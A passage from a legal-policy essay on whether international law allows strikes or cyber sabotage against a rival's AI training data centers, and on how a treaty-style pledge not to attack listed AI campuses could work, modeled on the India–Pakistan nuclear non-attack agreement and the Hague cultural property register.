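The attacker must also show that the rival can carry out an armed attack. Opinio Juris notes that Schmitt required actual capability when he wrote about Ukraine in 2022, but in 2025 accepted that the likely near-term acquisition of a nuclear weapon might be enough. A half-trained model is harder to assess than a nuclear program because nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. The attacker would need evidence that training will succeed, that the finished system could cause destruction on the scale of an armed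 attack, and that the rival could soon use it that way. Delaney notes that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes fully automated AI research as a warning line, but Delaney considers even that fuzzy.

Finally, the attacker must be about to lose its last chance to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that automated research would probably take months or years to produce a superintelligence, and that frontier data centers are too large and hot to move underground easily. This suggests that sabotage could work, but it weakens the legal case for acting now. If a campus will still be exposed next year, there is time for negotiations, sanctions or an offer of mutual inspections. The case is stronger if the rival is about to move its training into hardened bunkers, much as Schmitt worried that Iran could put a finished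 weapon underground.

Schmitt would give a state more leeway when its survival is at stake. That may justify accepting some doubt about an enemy's plans, but the state still needs evidence that such plans exist.

A strike motivated by fear that the rival will lose control of its AI is even harder to justify as self-defense. A state that causes an accident, however deadly, has not decided to attack anyone, so the intent requirement is not met.

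**A draft treaty that permits strikes.** *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to prevent superintelligence cites Article 51 and lets parties sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort. They would need credible evidence of a forbidden project, which could be in a country that never joined. A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies partly on a presumption that an unauthorized developer is trying to build a superintelligence if it violates the agreement's limits, for example with a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.

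States that joined the treaty might be able to consent in advance to strikes on their territory, though lawyers would argue about whether they could withdraw that consent. The treaty could not take away the rights of a state that stayed out, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under other treaties. Under the draft article, parties should minimize harm to civilians, but the target does not have to be a military objective. A strike could therefore comply with the treaty and still violate the law of armed conflict.

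### Cyber sabotage in peacetime

Stokes thinks cyberattacks on a rival's AI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Their legality depends mostly on their effects, and three prohibitions may apply.

The most serious legal obstacle is the ban on the use of force. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. Malware that ruins thousands of chips by shutting off their coolant would probably qualify. The closest real example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Israel and the United States allegedly used it in 2009 and 2010. States disagree about cyber operations that cause no physical damage. France does not rule out treating one as a use of force, and the Netherlands takes the same position on operations with a very serious economic impact.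 Under their approach, corrupting an expensive training run might qualify, but the loss of one commercial model would be a weak case.

Unlawful intervention means coercing another state in a matter it is free to decide for itself, and whether to develop AI is such a matter. If a saboteur keeps crashing training runs until the government agrees to end them, the coercion is clear. It is less clear if the saboteur secretly deletes a private company's model and demands nothing. Some lawyers would call this coercion because it deprives the government of the choice, while others require pressure on the government's decision.

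A breach of sovereignty does not require coercion. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that causing physical damage or a loss of function on another state's territory could be enough. Britain, however, does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. In its view, deleting the company's model might not violate international law unless it amounts to a prohibited intervention or a use of force.

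| Operation in peacetime | Most likely legal class |
|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit |
| Deleting a stored model without damaging hardware | Possibly a breach of sovereignty |
| Crashing training runs until the government agrees to stop them | Unlawful intervention |
| Ruining thousands of chips by shutting off their coolant | Use of force |
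| Destroying a campus and killing its staff | Use of force and probably an armed attack |

The class determines how the victim may respond. The victim may use force in self-defense only against an armed attack, which the *Nicaragua* judgment limits to the gravest uses of force. The United States treats any unlawful use of force as enough to justify self-defense. The victim can respond to lesser violations with countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful.

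A state that sabotages a rival's AI project may also be able to plead necessity. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may do so if breaking a rule is its only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and the plea cannot excuse a violation of a peremptory norm. A state with good evidence that an AI system was about to escape might use the plea to excuse a brief interruption of a training run, but it could not use it to excuse a missile strike.

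An operation has the same legal classification whether it is secret or open. A government that hires criminals to blow up a data center has still used force, although the victim may struggle to prove the government's involvement. Covert action is also hard to reconcile with a claim of self-defense, because Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report defensive measures to the Security Council immediately.

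### Two separate justifications

Even if the attacker proves everything that self-defense requires, it may use force only against military objectives. Being the reason for the war does not make the training campus a military objective. With no military customer, the campus makes no effective contribution to military action unless the attacker can show an intended military use. An expert quoted in the International Bar Association article *Airstrikes on Iran* applied the same reasoning to the American bombing of an Iranian nuclear site in 2025. She said that the United States had no right to use force, and that the law of armed conflict separately prohibited the attack because the site had no role in the fighting.

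The same evidence can sometimes help prove both the rival's intent and the campus's military purpose. An order assigning the finished model to a cyber command for a surprise attack would be one example. A government cannot prove either point if it knows only that its rival is ahead.

*Blurring the Line*, an essay on American counterterrorism, questions using principles of self-defense in place of the targeting rules. With AI, doing so would allow a sufficiently frightened government to bomb civilian buildings. In Schmitt's view, striking civilian objects also undermines the claim of self-defense, because such attacks cannot meet the legal requirement of necessity.

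Self-defense also has its own proportionality rule, separate from the rule on civilian harm. It limits the scale of force to what is required to avert the attack. Even if a campus were a military objective, destroying electronics across a continent to stop one training run would far exceed that limit.

A strike on a lawful military target can still be an illegal use of force. A country that bombs a data hall on its neighbor's military base without facing an attack violates Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, even if its pilots obey every targeting rule. It owes the neighbor reparation, and its leaders may have committed the crime of aggression.

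Lawyers disagree about whether a state that is already fighting its rival needs a new justification under the UN Charter for such a strike. Yoram Dinstein held that a state waging a war of self-defense could continue until the enemy was no longer a military threat. Schmitt thinks a state should reassess its right to use force when the conflict changes significantly, as when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites after a relative lull. A first strike on AI campuses during a quiet period in a war over Taiwan would probably call for the same reassessment.

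## Whether the law could support a pledge not to attack AI data centers

The law already forbids most attacks on a training campus that has no military customer, but governments disagree about several parts of that protection. States that publicly pledged not to attack a defined class of facilities could settle some of these disagreements among themselves.

### What a pledge would add

In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids a strike on a rival's data center unless the attacker is acting in self-defense. The few states that accept the last-window reading of self-defense could claim a right to bomb an unfinished AI project. They could join a pledge that gives up this claim for the facilities it covers. The pledge would need to waive the claim expressly because, under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, lawful self-defense can excuse a state for breaking some of its other obligations.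 States could also promise not to delete a company's model or crash its training runs, acts that may not violate the ban on force if they damage no hardware.

In wartime, a pledge could settle several disputes for the facilities it covers.

| Disputed point | Rule that a pledge could set |
|---|---|
| Does powerful hardware show an intended military use? | Not without other evidence |
| Can revenue that pays for a war make a campus a target? | No |
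| Is data an object? | Parties may not delete or alter civilian data, whatever its status |
| Is disabling a computer an attack? | Parties may not disable civilian computers, whatever the word "attack" means |
| May states outside Additional Protocol I attack civilian objects in reprisal? | No |

The United States, Israel and Iran could accept these rules for AI data centers without joining the Protocol or changing their views on other targets.

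### Proposals so far

SMEX makes the clearest demand: data centers should not be lawful targets, and military and civilian computing should be separate. Its executive director, Mohamad Najem, compares data centers to power grids and sewage systems. The two positions together outline a bargain, but SMEX has not specified which data centers the bargain would cover or what would happen if an army broke the separation.

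In its July 2026 statement to the UN's Global Mechanism, the ICRC asked states to agree on how existing law protects critical digital infrastructure and data, but did not propose immunity for a class of buildings, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026). A pledge recorded by the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Application of international humanitarian law* is likewise about discussing the existing rules on digital operations. UNIDIR suggests using the Global Mechanism to discuss voluntary norms on dual-use infrastructure and data. No government appears to have proposed a pledge not to attack AI data centers.

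### Possible legal bases

A state could start with a unilateral declaration. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced that France would stop these tests after its 1974 series. The International Court of Justice held in its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974 that the announcements bound France because France had made them publicly and intended to be bound. No other state had to accept them or promise anything in return.

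The Court also said that it would interpret such promises narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. New Zealand tried to revive its case in 1995, when France was about to resume underground testing, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests. A state that promised not to bomb data centers might similarly remain free to sabotage them with malware. An unconditional promise would also bind the state toward a rival that had promised nothing, so most governments would probably make their promise conditional on rivals doing the same.

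A government can also make a political commitment that it does not intend to be legally binding. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 other states later made the same promise. A similar commitment on AI data centers could spread quickly, but a government could abandon it without breaking the law.

Two or more states could instead conclude a special agreement. The Geneva Conventions, which nearly every state has joined, let states make such agreements on any matter they consider suitable, as long as the agreements do not weaken protection for the people the conventions cover. The United States and Iran could make one, but it would protect nothing until both consented, and consent is hard to get once states are fighting. Because the conventions mainly protect people, an agreement about data centers would get its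 legal force from the ordinary law of treaties.

Article 60 of Additional Protocol I provides a more specific model, the demilitarized zone. The parties can agree on one in peacetime or during a war, and may not extend their military operations to it if that would break their agreement. Normally they must remove all combatants and mobile weapons, make no hostile use of fixed military installations, and end "any activity linked to the military effort". They must also agree on what that last condition means. A training campus with no military customer could probably meet it, but a shared cloud site would first have to remove its military tenant. The drafters of Article 60 were thinking about territory, so it is unclear whether an officer who sends malware to a campus from another continent has extended military operations to the zone.

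States could base a ban on attacking data centers beside reactors on Article 56(6), which calls for further agreements on dangerous forces. To base a general pledge on it, they would first have to accept that an AI system is a dangerous force.

The last possible basis for a pledge is a norm that a UN group of experts adopted in 2015, which says states should not conduct or support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Each state decides what counts as critical infrastructure on its territory, and Britain included data centers in 2024. But the norm is voluntary, and it covers only cyber activity that already violates a state's international obligations, not missile strikes. It is useful mainly as evidence that states can agree on a list of things not to attack.

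A written treaty between rivals is the strongest of these options because it can cover attacks with bombs or malware, in peace or war. Matching unilateral declarations would be quicker and could come first.

### The India–Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan have had a similar treaty, covering nuclear facilities, since 1988. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, traces it to Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Pakistan then received intelligence reports that India might bomb Pakistani enrichment plants, and warned that it would retaliate against nuclear sites in Mumbai. In December 1985, the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and their officials turned the promise into a treaty over three rounds of talks.

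NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces the text, which has only three articles. Neither country may, directly or indirectly, take "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These installations include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. Each country must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations on January 1 each year and whenever anything changes.

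The treaty has no exception for military use. According to Mehmood, the countries exchange coordinates without distinguishing peaceful sites from military ones, although NDTV's *Explained* describes the lists as civilian. Outsiders cannot check which description is right, because only the 1999 lists are public. The treaty also doesn't provide for inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India feared that it would lead to inspections, and Pakistan gave way. A ban that applies regardless of how a site is used can work without inspections, because neither country has to prove what the other is doing there.

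Each country also decides which sites to list. In 1992, unnamed Pakistani officials reportedly complained that India had left out important facilities, but Mehmood argues that an incomplete list does not violate the treaty. He wants a joint commission to decide whether unlisted sites are legitimate targets.

The treaty survived its hardest test in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir. The four days of fighting killed around 70 people, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). The two countries launched missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* (2025) reports that no nuclear facility was harmed.

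After the ceasefire, rumors spread that India had struck a nuclear facility in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied it and said of the supposed installation, "we did not know about it" (The Independent). The IAEA found no sign of a radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. In August 2026, India's former defense chief, Anil Chauhan, said that a radar-seeking munition fired at targets near Sargodha, about ten kilometers from the hills, may have come down on them after finding no target (The Week, 2026). If so, India probably did not violate the treaty, which bans only actions *aimed at* causing damage. A pledge on data centers should therefore also require precautions against stray weapons.

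The exchange of lists also survived the 2025 crisis, when, as ThePrint reported, Pakistan claimed a right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. The two governments exchanged lists of nuclear installations again on January 1, 2026, for the 35th year in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

It is harder to show that the treaty caused the restraint. NTI credits the treaty but also says either side would hold back anyway, because an attack could spread radioactive fallout over both countries. Mehmood's evidence that the treaty itself had an effect is that both militaries seem to have spent less on air defenses around nuclear sites after 1988 and kept them at normal alert. He also expects that commanders would now need permission from their political leaders to attack such a site, which would slow a decision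 in a crisis.

Data centers do not create the same shared danger, because bombing one releases no fallout that could drift back over the attacker. Rival AI powers could still fear losing their own campuses in return, but that fear best restrains both sides when they have about as much to lose. India proposed extending the treaty to cities and economic targets in 1994 and again in 1998. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker, refused because it did not want to give up threats that help deter India unless India also pulled back troops and long-range weapons. A country that is behind in AI might likewise refuse to give up its ability to threaten the leader's campuses, or ask for something large in exchange.

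### The register of protected cultural property

The 1954 Hague Convention, which protects cultural property in war, makes protection depend on how a site is used. Under its rules on "special protection", reproduced in Refworld's *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property*, a state can apply to put important monuments, and shelters for movable works of art, on an international register. The site must have no military use and be an adequate distance from large industrial centers and important military objectives such as airfields.

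A center containing monuments counts as being in military use if soldiers or military equipment move through it, even in transit, or if war material is produced there. Armed guards are allowed. A site beside a military objective can still qualify for protection if the state promises not to use that objective in a war. If the objective is a port or railway station, the state must prepare in peacetime to divert all traffic from it.

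Once a site is on the register, neither side may attack it or use it or its surroundings for military purposes. During a war, the site must display a special sign and be open to international control. If one side breaks these rules, the other does not have to respect the site while the violation lasts, but whenever possible it must first ask for the violation to end. Otherwise, the site can lose its immunity only in exceptional cases of "unavoidable military necessity", and only the commander of a force at least as large as a division can decide that it exists.

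Few states have used the register. The whole of Vatican City has been on it since 1960, according to IAEA's *The Holy See and the NPT*, but most famous monuments stand in cities full of railways and government offices, which makes the register's distance requirement hard to meet. A 1999 protocol therefore created a separate list for "enhanced protection", which drops that requirement but still makes the state promise not to use the site for military purposes. States have used this list much more. Ukraine had 46 sites on it by December 2025, according to UNN's *UNESCO added 19 Ukrainian sites to the International List of Cultural Property*. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, gave 39 Lebanese sites provisional protection during the 2026 war, according to Mullally's *Unesco grants enhanced protection to 39 cultural sites in Lebanon* (2026).

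The Lebanese case shows that protection depends on which states have joined the treaty. ICOMOS Lebanon, a heritage organization, points out that Israel is a party to the 1954 convention but not to the 1999 protocol, so the rules on enhanced protection do not bind it. In August 2026, Israeli forces set off explosions near Beaufort Castle, one of the sites with enhanced protection. Experts could not assess the damage because the area was under Israeli occupation, according to The Art Newspaper (2026). A list of data centers would be just as weak against a state that had not accepted it.

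UNESCO checks reports of damage by comparing satellite images and visiting sites (UN News, 2026). Satellite images could show bomb damage to a data center, but not whether an army had been using it. A pledge that depends on civilian use would need much more intrusive checks than a register of monuments does.

### A sample clause

The treaty between India and Pakistan protects sites regardless of their use, so it needs no inspections. Such protection would be a bad rule for data centers, because an army could run its targeting software in a building that nobody was allowed to attack. The clause below therefore combines that treaty's yearly lists with the Hague Convention's ban on military use.

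1. A party may list any building on its territory that trains or runs AI models, if the site has at least 100 megawatts of computing hardware. The listing includes power and cooling equipment that serves only listed buildings.
2. No party shall attack a listed building in peace or war, including in self-defense or reprisal. This ban covers cyber operations that disable equipment, interrupt computing, or delete or alter data. It does not cover copying data.
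3. Each party shall give the others the location and operator of its listed buildings on January 1, and whenever a listing changes. The absence of a building from the list is not evidence of military use and does not reduce its protection under other law.
4. The listing party shall keep all military and intelligence work out of listed buildings, including the training of models to military order, and shall admit agreed auditors. It is not military use to train a general model that armed forces later run elsewhere.
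5. A party that finds military use shall notify the listing party and allow 72 hours for it to end, unless the building is supporting an attack that will happen sooner. Protection lapses only for that building and only while the use continues. Any attack must still comply with the law of armed conflict.
6. These rules apply whoever owns the building, and continue to apply if its host state enters a war. No party's armed forces may use a building that another party has listed.

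The base hall cannot qualify under the clause because its whole purpose is military. An enemy may still attack it in a war under the ordinary rules.

The shared cloud site cannot qualify while the army rents Hall 7. The nine civilian halls keep whatever protection proportionality gives them. If the army moves out and the site is large enough, the operator can ask the government to list the whole building and can offer hospitals and banks a safer place for their servers. That gives the operator a commercial reason to refuse military work. But the operator would have to block automatic transfers of military jobs to the building, because even ten minutes of such work would break the fourth rule.

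Suppose the government then lists the building but secretly lets the army return to Hall 7, and the enemy discovers this a few hours before the river crossing in the earlier example. The enemy does not have to wait 72 hours, but it still has to weigh the expected deaths of staff and hospital patients and look for a less harmful way to stop the model.

The training campus benefits most from the pledge. Its government can list all 18 buildings, and other parties then cannot cite powerful hardware, export revenue or a lead in AI as a reason to attack. They also cannot delete the company's stored models or crash its training runs, in peace or war. If the defense ministry orders a model that needs one building, the government must take that building off the list before work begins, and the other 17 keep their protection. Even if the campus did only a small military job, such as the weekly update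 of a targeting model, the building that held the chips for it would lose its protection while the work continued.

Protecting a campus in a third country would require the host's cooperation. The Emirates could list Stargate UAE, but it would then have to keep both its own forces and American forces out. The listing would have bound Iran only if Iran had also joined the pledge, in which case it could not have attacked the campus even after its war with the Emirates began in 2026.

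### Objections

Armed forces are unlikely to give up commercial AI. Under the clause, they could keep using it as long as they ran it in unlisted buildings, as the Pentagon already does in its reserved cloud regions. But they could no longer quietly rent spare chips at a listed campus during heavy fighting. A government that needed the chips could take a building off the list, but this would alert the enemy that something there had changed.

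The exception for general models is a more serious difficulty. Hardly any frontier developer with military customers could list its training campus without the exception, but it would let a campus keep supplying every new model to an army's classified networks and still be immune from attack. Under existing law, a standing agreement to do this might make the campus a military objective, so an attacker would be giving up a target that it may now be allowed to hit. States could narrow the exception to models that the company sells to everyone in the same form. A company that trained a special version for the army would then have to do that work elsewhere.

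Another problem is that military use cannot be seen from outside. Auditors could examine contracts, customer accounts and network connections, and the Hague Convention's international control is a precedent for letting outsiders in. They would have a good chance of noticing a three-month training run that occupied the whole campus, but could easily miss an intelligence agency that rented 0.4 percent of the chips through a front company. Operators would also resist showing auditors their customers' secrets. The pledge can work despite some undetected cheating, because a small hidden job gives the army little that it could not get elsewhere, but governments that will not accept even that much cheating will not sign.

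Some critics of the India–Pakistan treaty say its lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Mehmood replies that the two countries can make the coordinates too vague for targeting. The 1999 lists give only degrees and minutes. Combined with other sources of uncertainty, this locates a site to within a radius of up to six kilometers, an area of about 113 square kilometers. Vague coordinates would not work in a clause that protects particular buildings, and they would be pointless for a frontier campus, which anyone can find on satellite images. Because the campuses are already easy to find, an exact list would reveal little about where they are.

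An enemy would learn more from the campuses missing from the list than from those on it, as it would with a company's audited list of its civilian sites. A government with 20 large campuses, three of them doing military work, could make those three harder to identify by listing only 12 of the 17 civilian ones. An enemy that assumed every unlisted campus was military would then be wrong about five of the eight. But those five civilian campuses would go without the pledge's protection, and their owners might reasonably object.

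A dishonest government could also use the pledge to shield military computing. It could run a targeting model in a listed building, wait for a complaint, and move the model to another listed building before the 72 hours ended. States could respond by dropping the notice period after a second violation or suspending all of a repeat offender's listings. Giving notice may also reveal that the enemy has broken into the operator's network. The enemy could name the building without explaining how it knows, but the accused government could then deny the use. The exception for urgent attacks reduces the danger to the enemy's soldiers, but it also gives a government that wants to strike an excuse to skip the notice.

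Supporters of deterrence by sabotage, such as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, would object that the pledge protects the projects that frighten them most. A state that joined would give up its threat to disable listed campuses. Existing law already prohibits most such attacks in peacetime, so the state would give up less than it seems, but a government is most likely to want to keep the cyber operations whose legality is uncertain. A government that believes a rival's next model could end its independence will not promise to spare the campus in return for a promise about customers alone. It would probably also demand limits on what the campus may train, with inspectors to check them.
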